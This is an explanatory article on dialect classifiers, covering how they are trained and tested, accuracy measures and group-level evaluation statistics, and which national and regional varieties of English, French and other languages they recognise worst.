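# Uneven accuracy of dialect classifiers across regional varieties, and the speakers they serve poorly

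## What is a dialect classifier, and how is its accuracy measured?

A dialect classifier is a program that takes text or a recording of speech and predicts which regional variety of a language the writer or speaker uses. Given a few hundred words of English, it might return the label "New Zealand" or "Ghana". Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built them for English, Arabic, German, Spanish and several languages of India, among others. Dialect classification grew out of automatic language identification, and the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) treats it as a variation on that older task. The field has its own workshop, VarDial, which received a record 44 research papers for its thirteenth meeting, according to the preface of *VarDial 2026* (2026).

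A dialect classifier may label nearly every sample from one country correctly and mislabel most of those from another, and the same can happen between two towns in a single country.

### Languages, varieties and dialects

Linguists have no agreed test for whether two forms of speech are separate languages or dialects of one. The usual criterion is whether speakers understand each other, but this does not always match how people classify languages. Mandarin and Cantonese speakers cannot understand each other, yet people in China commonly call both dialects of Chinese. Danish and Norwegian count as separate languages even though their speakers largely understand each other. The word "variety" avoids the dispute because it means any form of a language that a group of speakers shares, whether or not schools and dictionaries endorse it.

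In everyday use, "dialect" often implies something rustic or incorrect, but in the linguist's sense everybody speaks one, including newsreaders. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) lists as a misconception the idea that only other people speak a dialect. NLP researchers use the word even more broadly. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an umbrella term for regional dialects, national varieties, cultural variants and the speech of social classes.

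Regional varieties seldom have sharp boundaries. In a dialect continuum, people in neighboring villages understand each other, but small differences add up with distance until people at the two ends cannot. The Romance-speaking lands from Portugal to Italy once formed such a continuum. Dialectologists map continua with isoglosses, lines between places where people use one form and places where they use another, and the isoglosses for different features rarely coincide. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to divide this gradual variation into separate categories.

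For English, the blocks are usually countries, and much of the literature groups them using a scheme by the linguist Braj Kachru. The inner circle includes Britain, Ireland and the countries to which settlers took English, such as Canada and New Zealand. The outer circle includes countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines, where colonial rule brought English to people who already spoke other languages. The expanding circle includes countries such as Switzerland, where people learn English as a foreign language.

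### Building a classifier

Building a dialect classifier starts with collecting language whose place of origin is recorded. *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (Dunn, 2019) used two sources to cover 14 national varieties. Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplied pages from national domains. Dunn counted pages under .ca as Canadian, for example, and excluded .com, which belongs to no country, and domains such as .tv and .ai, which sites use for other purposes. Twitter supplied posts from within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities. Dunn included a country only if each source held at least 15 million words of its English.

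The place then serves as the label. In a corpus of Saudi song lyrics, part of the training data for an Arabic contest at VarDial in 2026, each song's dialect label is based on its author's hometown or birthplace. People move, so place is an imperfect guide to how they speak. To reduce this problem, Dunn pooled random posts from one country into samples of exactly 1,000 words, about 59 tweets each, so that one visitor's tweet has little effect. This works as long as most people posting from Australia, for example, are locals.

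Next the builder turns each sample into numbers called features. The simplest are word counts, but features can also come from character sequences. *Spoken dialect identification in Twitter using a multi-filter architecture* (2020) describes a filter that uses strings of two to five characters to identify Swiss German tweets. These strings are short enough to capture spelling habits and word endings. Function words such as "of" and "was" reveal little about the topic, so researchers who study authorship favor them.

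Grammatical constructions take more work to extract. *Stability of Syntactic Dialect Classification Over Space and Time* (Dunn and Wong, 2022) used an algorithm to extract 6,119 recurring templates from 478 million words of tweets. One template is "it" followed by an auxiliary and a verb, which matches "it is set" and "it can go". Another starts with "ur", the online spelling of "your", and matches "ur new journey". The features of a sample are the number of times each template occurs in it.

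For speech, many builders now start from a neural network already trained on large amounts of audio, such as HuBERT. HuBERT's training procedure cuts a recording into frames of 20 to 25 milliseconds, sorts the frames into up to 500 groups by sound, hides some of them and trains the network to guess the group of each hidden frame. This training uses no dialect labels. The resulting network produces a numerical description of speech. In *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?*, Bystrich, Hamm and colleagues (2026) added two small layers on top of HuBERT and trained the result on labelled Swiss German. *Voxlect* (2025) does something similar for dialects around the world, and its starting points include Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

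Training means finding the weights that best connect features to labels. The English classifiers of Dunn and Wong are linear support vector machines, and these are easy to write down. For each variety *v* the model holds one weight per feature, and a new sample with feature counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets the score

score(*v*) = *b*ᵥ + *w*₁ᵥ*x*₁ + *w*₂ᵥ*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙᵥ*x*ₙ

where *b*ᵥ is a constant. The label is the variety with the highest score. If a construction turns up often in Irish samples and seldom elsewhere, its weight for Ireland will be high. Training sets the weights so as to leave the widest possible margin between the samples of different varieties.

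The last step is to test the classifier on samples that played no part in training. For each variety, Dunn used at least 12,000 samples for training, 2,000 for tuning the settings and at least 2,500 for testing. How the builder separates these sets matters a good deal. One of the two corpora in the Swiss German study has a single speaker for each dialect, so a model trained and tested on it could score well by recognizing the eight speakers rather than their dialects. Bystrich and colleagues therefore trained on one corpus, with 316 speakers, and tested on the other. Dunn and Wong trained on tweets from the second half of 2018 and tested on every month from 2019 to 2021. They held each city's share of the samples fixed, because a sudden increase in data from Wellington could otherwise look like a change in New Zealand English.

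### Asking a large language model

Some newer studies ask a large language model (LLM) to identify the dialect instead of training a classifier. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the sample and the list of possible labels. In few-shot prompting, it also gets a few labeled examples. *Exploring Data and Parameter Efficient Strategies for Arabic Dialect Identifications* (2025) covers both and adds a step in which ChatGPT lists words typical of each dialect, which then go into the prompt as clues. *INDIC-DIALECT* (Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences in 11 dialects related to Hindi and Odia to compare GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 with smaller models trained on those dialects.

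The Swiss German study went furthest in giving its model linguistic resources. The experimenters ran each recording through a program that transcribes speech sounds in phonetic script. Its transcriptions are unreliable, with a reported phone error rate of 33.3 percent. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then received the transcription, a Standard German translation, and a prompt telling it to act as a linguist and reply with only the name of the dialect region. In a fuller version, it also received dialect features from maps, a table of historical vowel changes, charts of the phonetic alphabet and a worked example. One of the researchers, who has linguistic training, did the same task with the same materials, which gives a human score to compare with the model's.

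An LLM's answers still need checking against samples of known origin, but users of the LLM no longer control what text it is trained on. Joshi and colleagues observe that it is hard or impossible to find out how language varieties are distributed in the training text of most large models.

### Dialect is not location

Dunn and Wong define dialect classification as predicting where the person who produced a sample comes from. Geolocation, a related task, predicts where a message or its sender is, and it can use any clue. If someone tweets about a flood and mentions Melbourne, the name is excellent evidence of where the flood is but almost no evidence of the writer's dialect, since a Scottish tourist would use the same word.

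A classifier that works from word counts will rely on the names of places and people, because they separate the countries so well. When Dunn and Wong listed the words with the most weight in their word-based model, the Australian list included "australia", "melbourne" and "sydney". The Irish list had "dublin", "galway" and "hurling", and New Zealand's had "jacinda", after the then prime minister Jacinda Ardern. Only a few entries, such as "mate" and "lads", looked like dialect. In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024) found the same problem in German posts from the messaging app Jodel, and suggest removing names before training.

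Topics are harder to remove. If the tweets from New Zealand happen to be about economics and those from Australia about rugby, a program could sort them by subject and score very well without using any difference between the two countries' English. *Syntactic Variation Across the Grammar* (2023) uses this example and addresses the problem by keeping the set of topics the same across places.

Dunn drops vocabulary and classifies on grammar alone. This removes place names such as "Melbourne" and "London", but it also removes real dialect evidence, such as "pop" versus "soda". Dunn accepts the somewhat lower score in return for more confidence that the model is responding to language. A high score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a program recognises dialects, and it helps to know which features produced it.

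### What people use classifiers for

Linguists use dialect classifiers to map variation. A classifier can weigh thousands of constructions at once, while a traditional dialect survey follows a few dozen words or sounds. The weights show which constructions differ from country to country, and two varieties that the classifier often confuses are probably similar in the features it uses. A classifier can also be tested on new samples, and *Finding Variants for Construction-Based Dialectometry* (Dunn, 2021) judges a dialect model by how well it predicts their region.

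Engineers use dialect classifiers, and the language identifiers they developed from, to select training data. The model in *Modeling Orthographic Variation in Occitan's Dialects* (2024) learned Occitan, a Romance language of southern France, partly from Wikipedia discussion pages that had passed through a language-identification filter. Text that such a filter wrongly rejects never reaches a model trained on the filtered data. Another use is checking where someone comes from, such as the writer of an anonymous letter in a police investigation or an asylum seeker without papers.

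### Accuracy, recall, precision and F-score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 samples from three varieties: 800 from A, 150 from B and 50 from C. The table below is a confusion matrix, which counts the labels the classifier gave to samples from each true variety. The numbers are invented.

| True variety | Label A | Label B | Label C | Samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 760 | 35 | 5 | 800 | 95% |
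| B | 55 | 90 | 5 | 150 | 60% |
| C | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| All | 845 | 130 | 25 | 1,000 | |
| Precision | 89.9% | 69.2% | 60% | | |

Accuracy is the share of all samples labeled correctly, which here is (760 + 90 + 15) / 1,000, or 86.5 percent. That is only 6.5 percentage points above the 80 percent that a program would get by answering "A" every time.

Recall is the share of a variety's samples that the classifier labels correctly. It is 95 percent for A (760 of 800 samples), 60 percent for B, and 30 percent for C. The classifier therefore mislabels 70 percent of C samples, most often as A.

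Precision, by contrast, is the percentage of a label's uses that are correct. The classifier answered "C" 25 times and was right 15 times, so its precision for C is 60 percent. Precision matters to anyone who has to act on the classifier's answer. C has low recall and higher precision, which means the classifier rarely gives that label and misses most of the people it applies to.

Builders can trade recall for precision by raising the threshold for accepting a text. The Swiss German tweet filter accepted a tweet only when the model put the probability that it was Swiss German above 64 percent, a setting meant to favour precision. A stricter threshold wrongly accepts fewer tweets but rejects more genuine ones.

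The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), F = 2PR / (P + R). For C, that is 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.40, compared with 0.92 for A and 0.64 for B. The ordinary average for C would be 0.45. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a variety cannot get a good F-score on precision alone.

Researchers get a single figure for the whole classifier by averaging its scores across the varieties. A macro average counts every variety equally, while a weighted average counts each in proportion to its number of samples.

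| Measure | Macro average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 61.7% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 73.1% | 85.3% |
| F-score | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Weighted recall always equals accuracy, and here all three weighted figures mostly reflect performance on variety A. Dunn's tables show results for each country above a weighted average. From the average alone, a reader could not tell a classifier that does fairly well everywhere from one that does very well on the largest group and badly on the rest.

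Accuracy and precision depend on the make-up of the test set, while recall for each variety does not. If the same classifier, with the same error rates for each variety, were run on equal numbers of A, B and C samples, recall would stay at 95, 60 and 30 percent. Accuracy would fall from 86.5 to 61.7 percent, and the precision of label A would drop from 89.9 to about 50 percent, because many more B and C samples would be mislabeled as A. Two studies can thus report very different accuracies for classifiers whose error rates match for speakers of every variety.

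## How is accuracy broken down by group of speakers?

Reporting recall separately for each variety is a simple form of disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's performance for each group of people and publishing the results side by side, not only as one average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a system that scores 90 percent overall while getting every sample from the smaller of two groups wrong.

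### Where the practice comes from

Other industries have similar rules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Face-recognition researchers have broken down their results by race, gender, age, pose and lighting since the early 2000s.

The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 percent of one existing test set and 4.4 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. According to Barocas and colleagues, later research found that the study led the companies to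 address the gaps.

Barocas and colleagues also distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance and account for everything else that could affect the result. They consider most of the famous examples exploratory. A dialect study that scores a classifier on a hundred towns and then picks out those with the lowest accuracy is also exploratory, and its list needs checking on new data.

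### Choosing the groups

Accuracy is easiest to break down by place, such as country or town, because each sample in a dialect classifier's test set is already labelled with one. Breaking it down by age, education or ethnicity is harder because web pages and tweets seldom include that information. Guessing it from someone's writing or photograph introduces errors and gives people labels they did not choose. Evaluators can collect new data and ask the participants, but this is slower and more expensive than using existing text.

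Each of Dunn's 1,000-word English samples combines about 59 tweets, so it has no single author and can't be sorted by age. A recall of 90 percent for a country is therefore the share of that country's combined samples that the classifier placed correctly. Its chance of correctly placing one person from one tweet is probably lower, since a tweet contains far less evidence.

Evaluators must also decide how finely to divide people, because broad groups can hide differences within them. Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Did You Locate Me?*, make this point about an earlier study of Twitter geolocation that sorted US counties into rural and urban. User numbers vary widely among rural places and among urban places, so two classes cannot show the whole effect of population.

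Narrowly defined groups have little test data, especially when they combine several characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 possible combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into a category called "other", which hides any problem specific to them. A dialect study that divided speakers from 14 countries by rural or urban residence and by four age bands would need data for 112 groups.

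Groups can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with dialect. Suppose that in each of two towns, a classifier gets 90 percent of long samples and 50 percent of short ones right. If 80 percent of the samples from town A are long, but 20 percent of those from town B, accuracy is 82 percent in A and 58 percent in B. Giving long and short samples equal weight brings both towns to 70 percent. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend reporting such weighted comparisons alongside the unweighted figures. They show mathematically that even the best possible model will generally have unequal accuracy when the groups' data differ. The unweighted figures still matter because the classifier mislabels a larger share of the samples from town B. Dunn's fixed sample size removes this particular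 difference.

Weighting cannot correct for people missing from a test set. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-identification system tested only on pictures in which another program had already detected a face, which excludes everyone whose face the detector missed. A dialect test set has the same problem if it contains only posts that a language identifier accepted as English. It excludes writers whose English the identifier rejected, and they may be the ones the dialect classifier would also get wrong.

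### Summary figures

A table of results for 300 towns is harder to read than one for three countries, so evaluators condense it. For example, four towns might have accuracies of 80, 70, 40 and 30 percent. In the formulas below, *a*ᵢ is the accuracy in group *i*, *K* is the number of groups and *ā* is the average of their accuracies, which is 55 percent in this example.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the four towns |
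|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | max *a* − min *a* | 50 points |
| Worst group | min *a* | 30% |
| Ratio | max *a* / min *a* | 2.67 |
| Mean absolute deviation | (1/*K*) Σᵢ \|*a*ᵢ − *ā*\| | 20 points |
| Standard deviation | √[(1/*K*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²] | 20.6 points |
| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ\| / (2*K*²*ā*) | 0.20 |

The largest gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. If both middle towns had 55 percent accuracy, the gap would still be 50 points, but the mean absolute deviation would fall from 20 points to 12.5. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every pair of groups and scales the differences by the average accuracy.

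Ratios can give a very different impression from gaps. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that wrongly rejects 1 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. The gap is 9 points, but members of the second group are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The ratio of the success rates, 99 to 90, is just 1.1, so comparing error rates is more informative for highly accurate systems.

A classifier can have a small accuracy gap between groups and still serve all of them poorly. If it is 30 percent accurate for speakers from each of four towns, the gap is zero, the ratio is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Evaluators should therefore also publish the worst group's accuracy.

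The choice of summary measure can change which system looks best. Mourad and colleagues compared fifteen programs for locating Twitter users, eleven of them entries in a contest. An entry from Fuji Xerox put 88.3 percent of users in the right country, against 79.8 percent for one from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. But CSIRO's entry had the higher macro-averaged F-score, which counts every country equally, with 0.57 against 0.54. Mourad and colleagues also tried a baseline that assigns every user to the most common country. It was more accurate, at 52.3 percent, than two of the four systems they trained themselves, but its macro-averaged F-score was 0.005.

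### How often people report results by group

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers published when they released 186 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They scored each release on seven topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it. One topic was unequal performance between groups, and 121 of the 186 releases (65 percent) included nothing on it. University developers averaged 1.62 on this topic and companies averaged 0.70. A company developer told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation.

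Outside evaluators scored much higher, averaging 2.64 across all topics against 0.77 for developers. Part of the difference arises because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these topics, but counted every developer's release whether or not it mentioned them. The scores measure how detailed an evaluation is, not how sound it is. The finding that most releases have no breakdown at all does not depend on this comparison.

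Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 400 speech technology studies in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*. The most common practice was to list an error rate for each group, such as speakers of each accent or regional dialect, without combining the rates into a single measure. Lin and colleagues argue that explicit measures would make studies easier to compare. Some studies also use significance tests, which check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

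### Small samples exaggerate the differences

If a classifier's true accuracy in a town is *p*, and the evaluator tests it on *n* independent samples, the measured accuracy will typically miss the truth by about one standard error:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For a town with a true accuracy of 60 percent and 20 samples, the standard error is √(0.24 / 20), or about 11 points. Measured accuracy would fall between 40 and 80 percent in 96 out of 100 such tests. Halving the error requires four times as many samples, and reducing it to 2 points requires 600.

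The formula assumes independent samples. Twenty recordings of one person are not independent, because that person's habits affect all of them, so an evaluator measuring accuracy for a town should count speakers rather than recordings.

Chance affects the extremes most. If 50 towns each have a true accuracy of exactly 60 percent and 20 test samples, the lowest-scoring town will score about 35 percent on average and the highest about 83 percent. A researcher could report a gap of nearly 50 points, name the worst town and look for what is wrong there, even though the classifier is equally accurate in every town.

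Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all of the usual summary measures overstate the differences for this reason, including the largest gap, the ratio and the mean absolute deviation. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, they give the exact size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

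Suppose true accuracies vary between towns with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each town has 20 samples. The true variance is 100 and the squared standard error is about 120, so the observed variance will be about 220. This gives a standard deviation of nearly 15 points, about 50% larger than the true one. To recover the true variance, an evaluator can estimate each town's squared standard error from its data and subtract the average from the observed variance.

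The overstatement of differences in accuracy grows as the groups get smaller. Breaking the same test set down by 100 towns instead of 14 countries will make a classifier look more uneven, even if its true accuracy varies as much between countries as between towns. Lum and colleagues warn against comparing unevenness across such breakdowns, using the example of a model that serves 15 age groups and 40 languages.

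An error margin around the summary does not necessarily help. A common way to get one is bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing data at random and recalculates the result each time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The 95 percent intervals for the variance between groups should have contained the true value, zero, about 950 times, but never did. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not fix this, because resampling adds a second round of noise. When the researchers subtracted the noise from both rounds, the intervals contained the true value 99.7 percent of the time.

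They then tried the method on a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. By the ordinary calculation, the model's recall for high earners clearly differed between races and age groups. After the correction, the data were consistent with no difference. This does not prove that recall is equal across groups, since small groups also make real differences hard to detect.

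### Shrinkage

The evaluator still has to report something for a town with 20 samples and a measured accuracy of 35 percent. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, begin with two simple options. The naive estimate takes each group's own result, here 35 percent, which is right on average but very noisy. The pooled estimate gives every group the overall average, say 60 percent, which is stable but ignores all real differences. Shrinkage is a compromise that moves each group's result part of the way toward the average:

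estimate = *w* × (town's result) + (1 − *w*) × (country's average)

*w* = (true variance between towns) / (true variance between towns + squared standard error)

With true differences of 10 points between towns and a standard error of 11, *w* is 100 / 220, or about 0.45. The estimate is 0.45 × 35 + 0.55 × 60, or about 49 percent. Most towns score this low partly because the classifier is weak there and partly because the sample was unlucky, and the estimate allows for both. With 200 samples instead of 20, *w* would be 0.89 and the estimate about 38 percent, because chance affects a large sample less. The formula uses the true variance that remains after the correction by Lum and colleagues.

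The idea goes back to the James–Stein estimator, from 1961, which shrinks all group estimates by the same proportion. That suits groups of equal size, but in most evaluations some groups have far more data than others, so Khodak and colleagues use weights that depend on sample size, as in the formula above. They also choose more carefully what to shrink toward. In their example, the groups are combinations of sex and age, and the estimate for women over 64 can borrow from the results for all women and for everyone over 64. For a dialect classifier, the estimate for a town could borrow from the results for its region. They set the amount of borrowing to minimize an estimate of the final error, which can be calculated without knowing the true accuracies. When several organizations had tested the same model on their own data, combining the group averages made the estimates more accurate in every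 setting they tried.

Herlihy and colleagues get a similar effect with regression. They predict each group's performance from its characteristics, such as age and gender, and add a separate term for each combination of characteristics so that the model can still fit unusual groups. A penalty keeps these terms small unless there is good evidence for them. The method estimated performance considerably more accurately than measuring each group on its own, especially for groups with fewer than 25 people.

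Shrinkage makes badly served speakers harder to find. If the classifier's true accuracy in a town is 35 percent, the shrunken estimate from 20 samples will still average about 49 percent. Shrunken estimates are closer to the truth over the whole country, but they make the towns where the classifier does worst look better than they are, especially where data are scarcest. An error margin helps evaluators notice this. The 49 percent estimate has a 95 percent range of about 34 to 63 percent, so an evaluator cannot rule out that true accuracy there is as low as 35 percent.

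An estimate for one place can also use data from its neighbors. In *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026), every method that used information from nearby or similar places had a lower estimated error than the ordinary methods in all 20 areas studied. This approach would help estimate dialect classifier accuracy only if neighboring towns tend to have similar accuracy.

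### Moran's I

The summary figures above would be the same if the four towns swapped places on the map. Moran's I, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, measures whether neighboring places have similar values. For *N* places it is

*I* = (*N* / *W*) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*a*ⱼ − *ā*)] / [Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if places *i* and *j* are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. If two neighbors are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations is positive and raises *I*. If one is above and the other below, the product is negative.

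If the four towns lie in a row with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.55. The deviations are 0.25, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.25, and their squares sum to 0.17. The products for the three neighboring pairs are 0.0375, −0.0225 and 0.0375, which sum to 0.0525. The formula counts each pair twice, so the sum in the numerator is 0.105 and *W* is 6. The result is (4 / 6) × (0.105 / 0.17), or about 0.41.

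If the same towns are arranged as 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, every neighboring pair has one town above the average and one below. The products are −0.0625, −0.0375 and −0.0225, the upper sum is −0.245, and *I* is about −0.96.

With no geographical pattern, the average value of *I* is −1 / (*N* − 1), which is close to zero for hundreds of places but −0.33 for four. Researchers usually test a result by shuffling the accuracies among the places many times and counting how often the shuffles give a value at least as high. Four accuracies can be arranged among four towns in 24 ways, and two of these (0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and the reverse order) give the highest possible value, 0.41. Chance alone would produce that value one time in twelve, so four towns are too few to establish a pattern.

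The result also depends on what counts as a neighbor. A researcher might choose towns within 50 kilometers, the five nearest towns or towns in the same county, and each choice can give a different *I*.

Noise in the accuracies generally pulls *I* toward the value expected by chance, because the noise in one town is independent of the noise in its neighbors. In the earlier example, with 20 samples per town, more than half of the observed variance was noise, so a real pattern would appear less than half as strong as it is. A low *I* from small samples is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has no geographic pattern. Shrinking each town's accuracy toward its neighbors' before computing *I* has the opposite effect, because it makes neighbors artificially similar.

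Moran's *I* does not depend on how large the differences are. Accuracies of 0.98, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.93 also give 0.41, although the classifier is accurate even in the weakest of those towns. The statistic also does not show which end of the row is weak, so a reader needs a map or a table of the accuracies next to it.

Even a map of accuracy doesn't show which speakers the classifier gets wrong. If accuracy in a town is 50 percent, the classifier might be right half the time for everyone, or always right for half the residents and always wrong for the rest. The residents it gets wrong could be older people, recent arrivals or an ethnic minority, and only data on individual speakers would show this. People who post online may also differ from their neighbors who do not.

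The cause is also unclear. A cluster of towns with low accuracy could mean that the training data included little from that region, that its dialect is close to that of the neighboring country, or that many residents grew up elsewhere. Any of these could produce the same value of *I*, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the amount of training data from each place and the wrong labels the classifier gave there.

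## Which national and regional varieties are recognised worst?

Canada, Australia, the United States and Britain had the lowest accuracy in one of the widest comparisons of dialect classification. Dunn (2021), in *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, extended the grammar-based method from English to Arabic, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. An algorithm derived a separate inventory of constructions for each language. As before, every sample had 1,000 words from either web pages or Twitter. Dunn allowed at most 25,000 training samples per variety from each source, which kept the countries that post most from dominating.

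### Dominant varieties of English and French

On English tweets, the classifier's F-score was 0.81 for Canada, 0.83 for Australia, 0.87 for the United States and 0.89 for Britain. It was 0.97 for India, 0.98 for the Philippines and Pakistan, and 0.99 for Malaysia. The classifier assigned 21 of every 100 Canadian samples to another country, compared with 2 of every 100 Philippine samples.

The inner-circle countries average 0.88 on Twitter and the outer-circle countries 0.97, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.004). On web pages the gap is much smaller, 0.95 to 0.98, but still significant (p = 0.018).

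The order of countries also changed between the two sources, so which country's English is recognised worst depends partly on the kind of writing. On web pages New Zealand had the lowest score, 0.91, while Australia was among the better ones at 0.97. The classifier most often confused American with Canadian English on Twitter, but New Zealand with South African English on web pages.

Results for French web pages were similar. Belgium scored 0.90, and France and Switzerland 0.93, against 0.99 for Algeria and 1.00 for Cameroon. The lower scores were not limited to Europe, since the Caribbean island of Grenada also scored 0.93. Germany had the lowest score for German, but the German web data are doubtful because three of the supposed national varieties came from the internet domains of Palau, Somalia and East Timor, which websites elsewhere probably use for other purposes.

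Dunn did not find that dominant varieties were weak in Spanish or Russian. Spain scored 0.94 on web pages and 0.95 on Twitter, close to the average for all Spanish-speaking countries. The lowest Spanish scores were Nicaragua's on web pages (0.89) and Uruguay's on Twitter (0.86). Costa Rica scored 1.00 on web pages but 0.89 on Twitter. Among Russian web pages, those from Estonia scored lowest, at 0.87, followed by those from Russia, at 0.90. This weakness is clearest in English and French, whose speakers live in countries across several continents.

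### Longer samples from 16 countries

Two years later, *Syntactic Variation Across the Grammar* tested English again with samples almost four times as long. Each sample had about 3,910 words and combined 250 tweets from the same place, one for each of 250 common words such as "know", "time" and "people". Dunn trained on 80 percent of the 49,107 samples and tested on the rest.

The study compared two grammars. The full one has 14,170 constructions, which can require a particular word, a grammatical category or a type of meaning in each position. The simple one has 1,045 constructions and uses only grammatical categories. The table gives F-scores from both of Dunn's studies. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the columns differ in sample length, grammar and set of countries.

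| Country | Web, 1,000 words | Twitter, 1,000 words | Twitter, 3,910 words, full grammar | Twitter, 3,910 words, simple grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Canada | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Ireland | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| New Zealand | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| South Africa | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
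| United States | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Bangladesh | – | – | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| India | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Indonesia | – | – | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Kenya | – | – | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Malaysia | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Nigeria | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Pakistan | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Philippines | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Zimbabwe | – | – | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Average of all varieties | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

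Inner-circle countries are no longer at a disadvantage. The seven countries at the top of the table average 0.95 with the full grammar, compared with 0.96 for the other nine. With the simple grammar, the seven average 0.79 and the other nine 0.77. Canada, which did worst in the earlier Twitter test, is near the top with the full grammar and well below average with the simple one.

New Zealand has the lowest F-score with the full grammar, 0.86, and Dunn and Wong had also found its English hard to identify. But the classifier missed 16 percent of the samples from New Zealand and the same share from Indonesia, so an Indonesian's text is as likely to be mislabelled as a New Zealander's. Indonesia's F-score is higher only because its precision was 1.00.

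The simple grammar widened the differences between varieties. India still reached 0.95, while New Zealand fell to 0.61, Indonesia to 0.53 and Zimbabwe to 0.51. Indonesia and Zimbabwe had the fewest samples, 546 and 767, which left only about 110 and 150 for testing. The standard error of their recall is therefore four or five points, far too small to explain a shortfall of 30 points from the average. A lack of training samples is a likelier cause, but it cannot be the only one, because Kenya scored 0.89 with 1,310 samples while Canada scored only 0.72 with 4,261.

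The classifier also confused some neighboring varieties mostly in one direction. With the full grammar, it labeled 17 Canadian samples American but only one American sample Canadian. Between Australia and New Zealand the counts were more even, 35 in one direction and 28 in the other, but New Zealand had about a third as many test samples as Australia, so these errors affected a larger share of its samples.

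### Areas within countries

The study also divided the 16 countries into 49 local areas. Dunn linked tweets to airports within 25 kilometers, then grouped the airports by distance, with some adjustment by hand. The areas have familiar names, such as Scotland or Texas, but were drawn without linguistic evidence. Dunn then used a separate classifier for each part of the world to tell its areas apart.

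| Classifier | Average F-score, full grammar | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland | 0.77 | Ireland, 0.94 | Scotland, 0.40 |
| North America | 0.69 | Western Canada, 0.82 | US Plains, 0.52 |
| South Asia | 0.68 | Dhaka, 0.97 | Uttar Pradesh, 0.14 |

These scores are much lower than the national ones because people in neighboring areas write more alike. The classifier recognized only 32 percent of Scottish samples and 46 percent of those from Northern Ireland, compared with 97 percent of those from the Republic of Ireland. Dunn considers the findings about Scottish English much less reliable than those about Irish English because Scotland had few samples.

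In North America, the weakest areas included the Plains (0.52), the American Midwest (0.57) and Nova Scotia (0.57). The classifier often confused the Midwest and the Plains with each other. Ontario and Quebec accounted for about a tenth of all errors. None of the most frequent confusions were between an American and a Canadian region.

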